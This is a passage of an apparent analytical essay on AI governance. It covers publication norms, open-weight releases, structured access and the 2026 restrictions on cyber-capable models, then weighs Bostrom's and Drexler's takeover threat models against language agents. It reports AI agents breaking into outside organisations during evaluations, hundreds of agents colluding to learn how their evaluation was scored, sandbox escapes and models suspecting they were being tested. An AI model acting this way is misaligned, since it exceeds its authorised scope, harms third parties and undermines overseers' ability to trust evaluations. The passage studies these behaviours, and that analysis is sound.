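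The GPT-3 paper, which appeared at the 2020 conference, shows the limits of this approach more clearly. It discussed misuse, bias and energy use at some length, as the organisers wanted. But OpenAI had already decided to offer the model through a paid online service and keep its parameters private. That decision, in which conference reviewers had no say, affected the risk of misuse far more than anything in the paper.

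### How the leading laboratories closed

The GPT-3 paper still gave the model's size and described its training data. In its March 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI withheld the model's size, architecture, hardware, training compute, dataset construction and training method, citing competition and safety.

Crootof had foreseen that an organisation might exaggerate the danger of its research to keep it private for selfish reasons, which she called the pretext problem. She proposed that laboratories explain what a system could do and why they were withholding it, so that others could publicly criticise unconvincing reasons. Such criticism might restrain a scientist who depends on the respect of colleagues, but it would be less effective against a company with millions of customers and competitors who would gladly copy its methods. And because OpenAI's two reasons supported the same decision,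 outsiders could not tell how much safety had mattered.

Many academics continued to publish, but the developers of the most capable models now sold access to a service. The premise that researchers publish by default therefore failed where it was most important. These developers did publish less, as recommended, but the arguments about misuse had little to do with their decision.

Governance researchers changed their questions too. For *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) surveyed 51 experts in April and May 2023 on 50 proposals for the leading laboratories. About 98% agreed that laboratories should review research for possible harms before publishing it, but this was the only proposal about vetting research papers. Most of the others concerned risk assessment, audits, security and the use of finished models. The named respondents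 included Dafoe and Shevlane, who both worked at Google DeepMind by then. Schuett and colleagues had invited people for their knowledge of the subject, so the result shows agreement among governance specialists, not necessarily among AI researchers in general.

### From papers to parameters

Once several companies knew how to build large language models, publishing a paper mattered less than releasing the trained parameters, or weights. In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of models whose weights it offered to approved researchers. Meta had no way to stop recipients from sharing the weights, and within about a week someone had posted them on a public file-sharing network. That July Meta released the successor, Llama 2, for anyone to download under a licence that allowed most commercial uses.

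The argument about open-weight models then centred on what to compare them with. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues proposed a test of "marginal risk", the additional harm an open model makes possible beyond what people can already do with closed models or older tools such as search engines. An analyst specifies the threat, estimates existing risk and defences, presents evidence of additional risk, and assesses how easily society could defend against it, stating the assumptions and uncertainties. They found that earlier studies of misuse had usually omitted some of these steps, so the evidence could not settle whether open models were more dangerous.

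The test is close to what Shevlane and Dafoe had proposed four years earlier, which also took into account what attackers already have and whether a defence exists. It helps avoid blaming a model for reproducing something in a library book. But each release also raises the baseline for the next, so the test shares the weakness of OpenAI's step-by-step comparison of GPT-2 versions. Shevlane and Dafoe's recommended approach, considering what decision the whole field should take, avoids this weakness.

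OpenAI applied a version of the test in August 2025, when it published gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. Chinese developers had already published strong open-weight models. Before the release, OpenAI's researchers fine-tuned gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, as an attacker might. The fine-tuned model was still weaker than o3, one of OpenAI's closed models, and in biology it was at most slightly more capable than existing open-weight models. This was much better evidence than OpenAI had offered in February 2019, although it justified the release only by comparison with what others had already published.

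### Selling the use of a model without handing it over

Shevlane had meanwhile come to think that publication was too narrow a subject. Shevlane's *Structured Access* (2022) pointed out that a file of trained parameters is both information that people can copy and a tool that they can use. Publishing the file gives away both, while a developer that keeps it on its own servers and answers users' requests provides only the tool.

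He argued that withholding some information is a poor way to prevent misuse, because there is rarely an amount that allows only good uses. For example, Microsoft's researchers worried that their chatbot DialoGPT produced offensive text, so they published the model without the last piece of code needed to generate any. Users who found replacement code online then had the full chatbot, while the rest had no working chatbot. Staged release had a related fault, since the smaller versions of GPT-2 were worse for harmless uses as well as harmful ones. A developer also cannot take back information after publishing it.

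Structured access requires two sets of controls. The first set, use controls, determines who may use the system and for what, for example by vetting customers, blocking certain requests, limiting the number of requests and monitoring use. The second set stops users from altering the model or copying it, since anyone with a copy could ignore the rules. A user could also train a new model on the old one's answers, which Shevlane called model stealing. In 2026 Anthropic was defending its models against this practice, which it called illicit distillation.

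His main example was GPT-3. OpenAI classed some uses as generally safe, banned others such as spam, and judged the rest case by case. It did not want customers to build open-ended chatbots, though one that answered only mathematical questions would probably have been acceptable. Later the same year, OpenAI released an open-ended chatbot of its own, ChatGPT, but it ran on OpenAI's servers, where the company could still monitor it and change its behaviour.

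The controlled online services that Shevlane described became the normal way to provide the most capable models. He acknowledged that OpenAI's motives were partly commercial. A company that charges for each request has good reason to keep its model private even if the model is harmless, so the spread of this structured access is weak evidence that developers were worried about misuse. A developer turning away paying customers would be better evidence.

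### The restrictions of 2026

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make the model generally available, because attackers could use its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. It gave the model to eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, for defensive work. Anthropic promised them up to $100 million in free use.

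The idea that developers would hold back a capable model for fear of misuse had looked naive in 2023, but it later became credible again. The premise that researchers publish by default still did not apply, since nobody expected Anthropic to publish the weights anyway. Restricting a commercial service is a different decision from withholding a scientific result, and it is easier to reverse.

Anthropic also had better evidence of danger than OpenAI did for GPT-2. It described flaws that the maintainers had already patched. For many others it published a cryptographic hash, a short code that is computed from a text but cannot be reversed to recover it. When Anthropic later reveals the details, anyone can compute the hash again and confirm that the company had them in April. This partly answers Crootof's pretext problem, because it lets outsiders check a claim about danger without increasing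 the danger. It cannot show that restricting the model was the right response, or that the publicity was unwelcome.

OpenAI reached a similar arrangement a few months later. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported in August that the company had delayed its next model, Astra, after tests revealed critical hacking abilities. In the meantime, OpenAI gave vetted defenders a more permissive version of an existing model. It began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September, first to a limited set of organisations and then to paying ChatGPT users. The public version refused advanced hacking requests.

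OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* describes two levels of access for approved defenders. Daybreak Blue provides general models with safeguards adapted to defensive work, such as reviewing code and analysing malicious software. Daybreak Red provides models trained for security research, which can also check whether an attack works. GPT-6 Cyber, released on 5 November, went first to a few approved customers, as Shao (2026) reported in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*. OpenAI rates the model's hacking ability "Critical" under its safety framework, according to Business Today's *An AI model that can hack?*.

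Anthropic now sells one model in two forms. Its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), dated 9 November, explains that Fable has strong safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations must apply for Mythos. If a Fable user asks for help with breaking into a system or with most kinds of biology research, software blocks the request and an older model answers instead. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports about 55% fewer blocks in early testing than with the previous version. Anthropic considers the safeguards equally robust, but the percentage alone does not show whether the software makes fewer mistakes or is more lenient.

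Anthropic introduced three levels of access for security work in October. Defense Access is for people who protect their own systems, and individual researchers with a record of reporting flaws may qualify. Red Team Access adds simulated attacks on systems the user has permission to test. Specialized Access covers power grids, flight systems and payments between banks, and Anthropic reviews each applicant with the US government.

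Anthropic tested these levels with ten hacking challenges, each attempted five times by its model Claude Opus 5.5. Without special access, the safeguards blocked all 50 attempts at the first request. With Defense Access, they blocked 46 at some point, and the other four succeeded. With Red Team Access, they blocked none, and the model completed 34. The controls separated the groups of users, which staged release could not do. But the trials are weaker evidence that the controls would stop a patient attacker who disguises the purpose of a request or steals an approved customer's account.

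Shevlane had suggested that governments might regulate access, and in June 2026 the US government issued an order restricting foreign access. The order led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all users, and opponents sued the government, as Hale (2026) reported in *'Way out of line'*. Access later resumed, at first for a set of US organisations. The withdrawal was possible because the models were kept on a server, whereas no government could have recalled a file that thousands of people had downloaded. It also meant that customers with no connection to the dispute suddenly lost access.

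### Who can check a closed laboratory?

Secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to find out what a laboratory is doing. Shevlane and Dafoe acknowledged in 2020 that openness gives outsiders some view of the projects inside laboratories, which they need to hold those laboratories accountable. If only the developer can examine a model, the public depends on the developer's word about its dangers and safeguards.

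One reply is that a laboratory can be open about some things and closed about others. Crootof, following Bostrom, distinguished openness about code and data from openness about capabilities, safety methods and plans. OpenAI sold access to GPT-4 to anyone but explained little about how it made the model. Anthropic did nearly the opposite with Mythos Preview, publishing a 244-page account of a model that the public could not use, as *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* describes. Such an account is useful, but readers without access to the model cannot repeat its tests.

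Shevlane proposed that outside researchers study private models remotely. A researcher could send the laboratory a program to examine the model's inner workings, and the laboratory could run it and return the results. Approved researchers might receive deeper access if they agreed not to share details that would help someone copy the model. These arrangements would preserve some of the scrutiny that open publication allows, but they depend on the laboratory's cooperation.

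Three outside organisations, the UK government's AI Security Institute, METR and Frontier Design, examined the model behind Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 before its release. In the 2023 survey, 98% of the experts wanted laboratories to commission such audits, although an auditor whom the laboratory chooses and pays may hesitate to publish an embarrassing result. Most respondents also supported two kinds of scrutiny that laboratories would control less, but with less enthusiasm. Giving independent researchers access to deployed models came 38th out of 50 proposals in average agreement, and 15% opposed letting researchers from rival laboratories examine models before release.

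Testing the finished model may also become less informative. Anthropic ran more than 1,800 scenarios in which most tasks could be solved only by escaping from a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed computing environment. Mythos 5.2 used files or passwords from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of the scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. But suspicion of being tested appeared more often in its output than in that of other recent Claude models, except Fable 5.2. Anthropic accepts that this makes the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict. Outsiders who can only send requests to a model have the same problem, which strengthens the case for also letting them examine its training and inner workings.

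Critics also object that structured access concentrates power in a few companies. Shevlane replied that publishing a model does not distribute power as evenly as people think. Someone who downloads it can use it freely but has no say over how anyone else uses it, and a surveillance system helps an employer much more than an employee. This is a fair criticism of the slogan that open models are democratic, but it does not justify leaving the decisions to developers, and Shevlane himself wanted governments or independent bodies to set the rules. Anthropic suggested in April that an independent body might eventually be the best place for large security projects of this kind, but in October the company was still deciding most applications itself.

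The restrictions also inconvenience the people they are meant to favour. Defenders complained in 2026 that leading models often refused legitimate requests. According to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026), some security researchers told TechCrunch that the limits on Daybreak Blue left them worse off than attackers, who could use open-weight models with the safeguards removed. Whether they are right depends on how far open-weight models lag behind the restricted ones. While the gap is large, vetted defenders can find and repair flaws that attackers would miss. Once an open-weight model can find the same flaws, refusing to help unvetted defenders no longer stops attackers from finding them.

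## Did threats pictured as autonomous agents survive language models?

Limits on who may use a model protect against people who would misuse it, but before GPT-2, many researchers worried more about the AI system itself. They pictured a single machine that pursues a goal, outwits the people who built it and takes control of the world. By 2023, language models had made this seem like the wrong kind of machine to fear. Then developers trained language models to work on long tasks, and in 2026 some of these systems broke into computers without authorisation.

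### The agent in *Superintelligence*

Bostrom's 2014 book starts from two ideas about goals. The orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, so a very capable machine need not share human values. The instrumental convergence thesis is that very different goals call for similar means. A machine whose only goal was to make paperclips could make more of them if it kept running, acquired resources and became more intelligent, so people who wanted to switch it off would be an obstacle.

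In Bostrom's takeover scenario, programmers build a system that is good at AI research, and it improves itself until it surpasses them. It then plans in secret while appearing cooperative. When it finally acts openly, it might start by killing humans to remove opposition, according to *Superintelligence 8*, a summary for an online reading group. Bostrom calls the switch from cooperation to attack a treacherous turn. If a system could behave this way, its good behaviour in tests would be weak evidence that it is safe.

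The scenario also requires one system to get far ahead of its rivals. Bostrom calls this a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning a lead in technology and other resources sufficient for complete world domination. *Superintelligence 7* (Katja Grace, 2014) summarises his reasoning that leading projects in the past were typically a few months to a few years ahead of the next. A lead of that size would hardly matter if machines took decades to go from human ability to something far beyond it, but if they took weeks, the leader could finish before the runner-up started. Even a rival that started slightly later could be far behind at the critical moment, because progress would be accelerating.

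This picture combines three claims, and different proposals depended on each.

| Claim | Content | Proposals that relied on it |
|---|---|---|
| Construction | Programmers specify an objective, and the system learns by trial and error to maximise it | Research on objectives that remain safe when a machine pursues them to the limit |
| Behaviour | The system pursues its goal over long periods and works around interference | Containment, outside oversight, and more time for safety research before deployment |
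| Distribution of power | One system or project gains a decisive lead | Government monitoring of projects, international collaboration, and agreements to avoid a race |

Bostrom was least committed to the claim about how such a system would be built. He also considered other routes to superintelligence, such as copying a human brain in software. Reinforcement learning became the usual example in later work, partly because a reward is an easy stand-in for a goal and partly because AlphaGo had learned from a reward.

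The claim about power supported the most ambitious government measures. Bostrom thought states that foresaw an intelligence explosion might monitor the leading projects or take control of them. Large projects would be easy to watch, but a small one kept secret from the start might escape notice, especially if it could finish using published research. Formal models of races between projects relied on the same claim.

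Dafoe's 2018 agenda adopted the idea of a decisive strategic advantage but depended less on the rest of Bostrom's account than its reading list suggests. It lists four sources of catastrophe: lasting totalitarianism, war between great powers, superhuman AI with the wrong values, and competition that gradually forces people to give up what they care about. Only the third requires a machine that escapes control, so most of Dafoe's political questions would have remained even if Bostrom's idea of an autonomous agent had been refuted.

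### Drexler's alternative: services without an agent

An older debate was about whether advanced AI had to be an agent. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested that developers could build tools instead. Google Maps, for example, calculates a route, and the driver decides whether to take it.

K. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, developed this idea much further in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), which proposed that general intelligence could take the form of a large collection of AI services, including one that develops new services. LessWrong's *AI Services CAIS* defines a service as a system that delivers bounded results for a task, using bounded resources in bounded time, whereas an agent with an open-ended goal has no such limits.

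Drexler's example was translation. An AI translator could draw on superhuman knowledge of history, psychology and chemistry, since all of it helps with difficult texts. But its task ends when the text is translated. If its developers optimised it for quality and efficiency, any computation used for something other than translation would be wasted.

Drexler then answered two arguments that agents were unavoidable. One was that AI which improves AI would naturally become a self-improving agent. He replied that AI research consists of human tasks, so if AI can gradually automate human tasks, it can automate AI research too. Researchers would use AI tools to build better AI tools, and no system would need to modify itself.

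The other reason was that agents would be too valuable to resist. Drexler thought people wanted particular results, such as a proof, a spacecraft design or care for a patient. None of these requires every possible ability, and a general capacity to develop new services could supply any that were missing. He also thought services would be safer, because engineers could test components separately, restrict the information each one received, and have independent systems check one another's work.

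He thought people would probably build agents unless someone actively prevented it, because so many wanted to create artificial general intelligence. He hoped powerful services would come first and help people manage the agents. He also warned that services might begin to behave like an agent when they interacted, and that people might deliberately build systems with open-ended goals such as making money.

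Critics replied that users would want agents anyway. The essayist Gwern Branwen had already made this case in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016). A tool has to wait for a person to approve each step, so an agent is faster and cheaper. An agent may also learn better, since it can choose which experiments to try. Someone who wants to make money may just want a system that does it without supervision, whatever services are involved.

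Drexler and his critics were comparing different things. Drexler argued that agents could achieve very little that services could not, and he may well be right. His critics asked how much human attention each would take. Even if a pool of services can do everything an agent can, somebody has to choose the services, combine them and check the results, and people will pay to avoid that work. In a later interview with 80,000 Hours, Dafoe described the same pressure more generally, saying that technology merely opens a door and that military and economic competition forces people through it.

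Drexler also had a partial answer to this. He distinguished tactical decisions, where speed often matters most, from strategic ones, where quality matters more. A machine that can make an excellent strategic decision can also suggest it to a person, and senior decision-makers would probably want to keep their authority. This is plausible for a general or a chief executive, but much less so for ordinary work like writing software or handling correspondence, where most people would gladly give up authority over the details.

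### Why language models seemed to refute the picture

GPT-4 did not resemble Bostrom's agent in construction or behaviour. Most of its abilities came from learning to predict text, and OpenAI used human feedback mainly to make it more helpful and less offensive. It had no goal that lasted from one conversation to the next. It answered a question and stopped, and a person usually read the answer before it had any effect.

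Language models could also interpret the intent behind instructions. Bostrom had imagined a machine that is told to make people happy and puts electrodes in their brains. A language model could explain why nobody who gave that instruction would want that result. In *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, his 2023 review of his own report, Drexler observed that a system could consult a model of human approval before acting. He added that, since most AI nightmares involve felonies, it might also be useful for the system to consult the law.

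Bostrom expected a superintelligence to understand what its programmers had meant, so language models' grasp of human wishes was a weaker objection to his argument than people often assumed. In his example, a machine built to make people happy would still implant electrodes in their brains, because its goal was to make them happy, not to do what its programmers meant. With language models, however, machines understood human wishes before anyone had given them powerful long-term goals, so developers could use that understanding when they specified the goals. Bostrom's argument had largely assumed that programmers would have to do this without such help.

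In the 2023 review, Drexler thought his abstract model fitted the world of language models well, although the technology was far from anything he had anticipated. People did use AI as a set of services, including translation, summaries, medical answers and programming. But he had expected a specialised system for each service, and a single general model provided them all.

He conceded that this generality significantly, though not decisively, undercut one of his arguments against agents. In 2019 he had said that putting every ability into one system would be needlessly complicated, but language models showed that training could do it without anyone designing the parts. He also noticed that a model trained on human writing can play almost any character, including one that plans to conquer the world. He concluded that general agents now looked easier to build than he had thought, and that people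 would probably build them.

Meanwhile, philosophers were questioning Bostrom's reasoning about how AI would behave. AI Frontiers' *Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers. That Doesn't Mean They're Not Risky* describes 2024 work by J. Dmitri Gallow of the University of Southern California, who found gaps in the argument that an AI would tend to use harmful means to achieve its ends. He accepted that instrumental convergence contained "grains of truth" but thought it came nowhere near making catastrophe the default outcome. His criticism applies to any goal-directed machine, whether or not it contains a language model, so answering it takes evidence about how often real systems adopt harmful means, and later developments in engineering are not enough by themselves.

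Language models made far more people afraid of something like the original picture of AI takeover, even though they had seemed to refute it. Baum (2024) noted in *Assessing the Risk of Takeover Catastrophe from Large Language Models* that the possibility of takeover had become a major subject of public discussion since ChatGPT and GPT-4.

### Were agents made from language models safer?

In the spring of 2023, programmers began to build agents around language models. A short program stores a goal in ordinary English and prompts the model for a plan. The program carries out the first step, perhaps a web search, adds the result to a written record, and prompts the model for the next step. The program as a whole pursues a goal, even though the model still only produces text.

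In *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe* (2023), the philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argued that because a language agent stores its goal and plans as readable text, people can predict its behavior much as they predict one another's, from its apparent beliefs and desires. They thought the rise of these agents should reduce the estimated probability of losing control of a general AI by about a factor of ten.

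Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini believed that language agents helped with three known difficulties. One is reward misspecification, where the reward does not match what the designer wanted. OpenAI trained a program on a boat-racing game that gave points for hitting targets, and the boat went in circles collecting points without finishing the race. A language agent does not need such a score because its user can write "win the race".

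A second difficulty is goal misgeneralisation, where a system learns the wrong goal from a correct reward. In one experiment, a program was trained to reach a coin that was always at the right-hand end of a level. When the experimenters moved the coin, the program still ran to the right. A language agent can be told in words to get the coin. The third difficulty is that people cannot work out a neural network's goal by reading its parameters, whereas they can read a language agent's plan.

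Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's argument was reasonable for the systems of early 2023, but it assumed that only the written goal mattered. The underlying model also has tendencies from its training, which affect how it interprets the goal and which plans it proposes. Its written reasoning may not accurately describe how it reached a decision either. A commenter on the online version asked them about attacks on the underlying model, pointing out that earlier work on a similar design had needed expensive protections. The commenter also suspected that such agents might be too slow to compete, which would give developers a reason to replace the readable parts with something faster.

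Another objection was that obedient agents are useful to criminals. Kirk-Giannini replied that the argument concerned catastrophes in which humans lose control of a system, not harm by malicious users. That is a fair defence of what the two philosophers had claimed, but it means their factor of ten was not an estimate of how much safer the world would be overall.

Chan and colleagues gave the opposite warning in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (2023). They treated agency as a matter of degree. A system is more agentic if it can achieve a goal without detailed instructions, affects the world without a person in between, pursues a definite objective, and plans far ahead. None of these features requires consciousness or superhuman intelligence.

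"Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems" (2023) predicts that strong economic and military incentives will lead developers to keep making systems more agentic, and it calls for anticipating the harms. It also says that calling a system agentic does not excuse the humans who build and use it. Treating agency as a matter of degree avoids a weakness in the debate between tools and agents, which had often treated the two as separate kinds of machine. A chatbot that gains web access, then a memory, then permission to run programs becomes more agentic with each addition, even if no one ever decides to build an agent.

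The forecast about incentives was correct. Within three years, the leading companies were all selling agents, mostly for programming, where a customer saves money each time the system finishes a job without human help.

### Reinforcement learning returned on top of language models

Developers soon found that a plain language model in a loop was not very good at long tasks. It would make a mistake and continue without detecting it. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a language model trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. Companies then applied similar training to programming and computer use.

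The reward comes from software that checks each result, for instance by running tests on the code the model has written. The model learns to plan, notice errors and try again because these habits make success more likely.

The method brought back two of the difficulties that language agents were supposed to ease. Software tests only approximate what a programmer wants, as points did in the boat race, and a model can sometimes pass by exploiting a flaw in the test. It may also learn a general habit of getting good scores when its developers meant it to be useful, and an instruction in plain English does not remove that habit. The factor of ten therefore applied to a design that developers began to abandon within about eighteen months.

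The premise that developers would build powerful AI through reinforcement learning from scratch turned out to be wrong. The systems of 2026 learned from human writing before they received rewards for completing tasks, so they start with a broad understanding of human wishes that AlphaGo Zero never had. But research on badly specified rewards still proved useful, even though most of it involved games and simulated robots.

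### How long can these systems work?

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures the length of the tasks a model can complete. It times skilled people on the same tasks, then estimates the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, which it calls the model's 50% time horizon. A horizon of one hour means the model completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person an hour, though the model itself may finish much sooner.

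| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 (test) | at least 16 hours |

The values up to Claude Opus 4.5 come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* of January 2026. In March 2026 METR corrected its method, which lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%. A full 20% reduction would give Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of about four and a quarter hours. The value for Claude Opus 4.6 appears in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* of June 2026. METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May and warned that its current tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

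The rate of growth is also uncertain. METR's January figures imply that the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every seven months since 2019. In May the UK's AI Security Institute estimated a doubling time of 4.2 months for a stricter measure, the task length at which models succeed 80% of the time. Over a year, the horizon would grow about seventeenfold at the fastest rate, sevenfold at the institute's rate, and just over threefold at the slowest.

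The main change holds despite this uncertainty. A model that could usually manage only a few minutes of skilled work in 2023 had successors that could manage many hours in 2026. The argument that language models cannot pursue anything for long no longer applies to the leading ones.

However, a time horizon measures competence at tasks that people have assigned. Unlike much ordinary work, these tasks have a clear end and a definite test of success, and the 50% success rate used for the measurement would be unacceptable in most jobs. The measurements also don't show what a system does when its instructions conflict with the easiest way to succeed, which matters more to Bostrom's claim about behaviour than how long a task the system can complete.

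### The agent incidents of 2026

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running in an evaluation of hacking ability broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and on 20 July OpenAI found that its agents had probably carried it out.

METR published an independent investigation in August. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. METR concluded that the main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored, more than stealing the answers.

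This resembles parts of Bostrom's picture quite closely. The agents had a limited task and pursued it by unauthorised means, against an organisation outside the test. Breaking into a company helped their score, much as acquiring resources helps an agent make paperclips. One would also expect this behaviour from a system whose training rewarded high scores.

The incident differs from Bostrom's scenario in equally important ways. The agents' aim was apparently limited to the evaluation, and METR's finding about motive does not suggest a wider plan to gain power or prevent a shutdown. People discovered the attack within days and contained the agents, whereas Bostrom's agent would have waited until nobody could stop it. The incident is therefore good evidence that language models can use harmful means to achieve a narrow goal, but weak evidence about whether they have lasting ambitions.

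There were other cases. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during evaluations it had set up wrongly, some of them as early as April. In September, according to The Next Web, the UK's AI Security Institute reported on a simulated test of GPT-6 Astra before its release, with OpenAI's safeguards against hacking switched off. The model completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its task in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Reuters reported later that month that OpenAI had shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

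Most of the systems in these cases were working on hacking exercises, an unusual setting in which breaking into computers is the purpose of the task and a model may confuse a real target with a simulated one. The figures don't measure how often an agent that books travel or edits a spreadsheet will exceed its instructions. But the cases do answer one part of Gallow's objection, since harmful means are no longer only theoretical.

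Bostrom's claim about pursuing goals over long periods looked false in 2023 but, at least in this limited form, had become true of systems that companies were training and selling by 2026. It is still unknown whether these systems have goals that persist from one task to the next, and whether they would conceal them. Better test results will not easily settle these questions when a model's output shows suspicion of being tested, as that of Mythos 5.2 did. The suspicion may be a harmless effect of training on many tests, but anyone who takes the idea of a treacherous turn seriously would distrust good results from such a model.

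### Did one system gain a decisive lead?

By late 2026, nobody had gained anything like a decisive strategic advantage. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all announced leading models within four weeks in September. Critics of Bostrom's claim about power had expected such a close contest.

Katja Grace's notes on the book include a dissent by Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. He argued that new technologies usually spread, because inventors earn more by selling an invention widely than by keeping it to themselves. He added that a small group with better technology tends to progress more slowly than the rest of the world combined. He estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold jump in productivity to outcompete everyone else. Even then, its work would be equivalent to ten trillion dollars of ordinary spending, a modest fraction of world output.

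A reader objected that a project need not outproduce the world if it could defeat the main armies or steal what others produced. Christiano answered that AI looked better suited to productive work than to war, and that a government would be more likely to seize a rich company's assets than to lose its own to the company. The US order that led Anthropic to withdraw two models in June 2026 gives the second point some support, since a state restrained a leading developer quite easily.

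Christiano did allow for an exception. A company with 0.01% of the world's resources might suddenly hold 90% if one kind of resource, such as the capacity for AI research, became overwhelmingly important before others noticed. AI research has become much more valuable since 2014, but this happened over several years and in public, so rivals had time to invest.

The automation of AI research could still change this. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. The figure is hard to interpret because the company rated the work with its own models and people still supervised it. If it reflects a real increase in speed, a developer a few months ahead might begin to widen its lead, as Bostrom feared. If other companies are automating their research at a similar rate, their relative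 positions may stay much the same while they all move faster.

Drexler foresaw how AI development would be automated better than Bostrom did. Developers are using AI to build the next AI, and no single machine is rewriting itself in secret. But Drexler had hoped that bounded services under human direction would do the work, and companies are giving more and more of it to agents.

The Hugging Face incident also complicates the idea that the threat would be a single system. Grace noted in 2014 that an AI could be extremely capable in total yet have no strategic advantage, because different people would control different copies and use them for different purposes. Drexler thought collusion among advanced systems would be fragile if developers gave them different knowledge and roles and no memory of earlier dealings. In July, hundreds of agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart worked together.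 They belonged to one company and had similar tasks, which made cooperation easier. Nobody yet knows whether agents that serve rival customers would also cooperate.

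## Who was expected to lead AI development, and who did?

In 2018 nobody could have named OpenAI, Google and Anthropic as the leaders in AI development in 2026, since Anthropic did not yet exist. Governance researchers still had to assume something about who would build advanced AI, because a rule that works for a university may be useless against an army or a team working in secret.

### Five candidates

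Some researchers feared that a small hidden team could build artificial general intelligence. Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum (2020), in *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy*, list three earlier proposals for worldwide surveillance to find such teams, by Hughes (2007), Shulman (2009) and Dewey (2015). They write that a project could arise anywhere with enough talented researchers and "modest computing resources".

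Others expected a state to lead. Shulman worried that nations would compete to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can reason across many subjects, because it could give them economic and military dominance. Bostrom also thought governments might take over the leading projects.

Kai-Fu Lee, a technology investor who had run Google's business in China, made the best-known case that China would lead. In *AI Superpowers* (2018) he argued that researchers had already made the main discovery, deep learning (the training of large neural networks), and that success now depended on applying it, which required plenty of data, determined entrepreneurs, competent engineers and a helpful government. China had all four, and its people produced enormous amounts of data by paying for meals, taxis and bicycles with their phones.

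Ding (2018) was more sceptical in *Deciphering China's AI Dream*. He built an index of national AI potential from measures of hardware, data, research and commercial activity. China scored 17 and the United States 33, and China led only in data.

An established laboratory was another obvious candidate. Dafoe opened his 2018 agenda with a scenario in which "a leading AI lab" realises that a big push could give it superhuman abilities in fields such as persuasion, hacking or AI research within 6 to 24 months. He did not name the laboratory, but after AlphaGo most readers would have thought of DeepMind.

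The last candidate was an open community of academics and volunteers. Ben Goertzel, who led two open-source AGI projects, preferred that such a community lead because he thought large corporations concentrated wealth and influenced government policy in their favour. Yampolskiy and Fox proposed in 2013 that research institutions set up boards to stop dangerous AGI work, modelled on the boards that review experiments on people. Such boards would matter only if much of the dangerous work took place at universities.

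### Two surveys of AGI projects

For *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy*, Baum (2017) searched journals, conference proceedings and the web for every active project and found 45, spread across 30 countries. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, which published the survey, names the three largest as DeepMind, OpenAI and the Human Brain Project, a European academic programme based in Lausanne.

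Fitzgerald and colleagues repeated the count in 2020 and found 72 projects in 37 countries, up from 45 projects in 2017. Their wider search, which added Crunchbase, a database of companies, and GitHub, a site where programmers share code, found 25 projects that had been active in 2017 but that Baum had missed. Including them raises the 2017 total to 70, so the real growth over three years was two projects.

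| | 2017, as first counted | 2017, revised | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All projects | 45 | 70 | 72 |
| Private company | 11 | 32 | 39 |
| Company with public shares | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| University | 20 | 21 | 15 |
| Non-profit | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| Government | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| No institution | 2 | 4 | 7 |
| Some code freely available | 25 | 32 | 33 |
| Known military connection | 10 | 10 | 9 |
| Large (roughly 50 or more staff) | 4 | 4 | 4 |

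A few projects belonged to two kinds of institution, so those rows add up to slightly more than the totals.

The surveys had already weakened the case that militaries would lead AI development. Fitzgerald and colleagues identified only nine projects with military connections in 2020, and most of those connections were grants for basic science. They found no sign in public records that any military was pursuing AGI for major strategic purposes, although a secret programme would not have appeared there.

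The researchers found six projects that had been active in 2017 without being publicly visible, and they thought about as many might be hidden in 2020. But the six from 2017 were all small, with perhaps 15 full-time staff at most, and none went on to lead the field.

The number of university projects fell from 21 to 15, mainly because professors had retired or moved to other work. Fitzgerald and colleagues expected more retirements to reduce the number further. They did not mention the cost of computation as a reason, though it soon became the main obstacle for academics.

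### Which of the leaders of 2026 were on the list?

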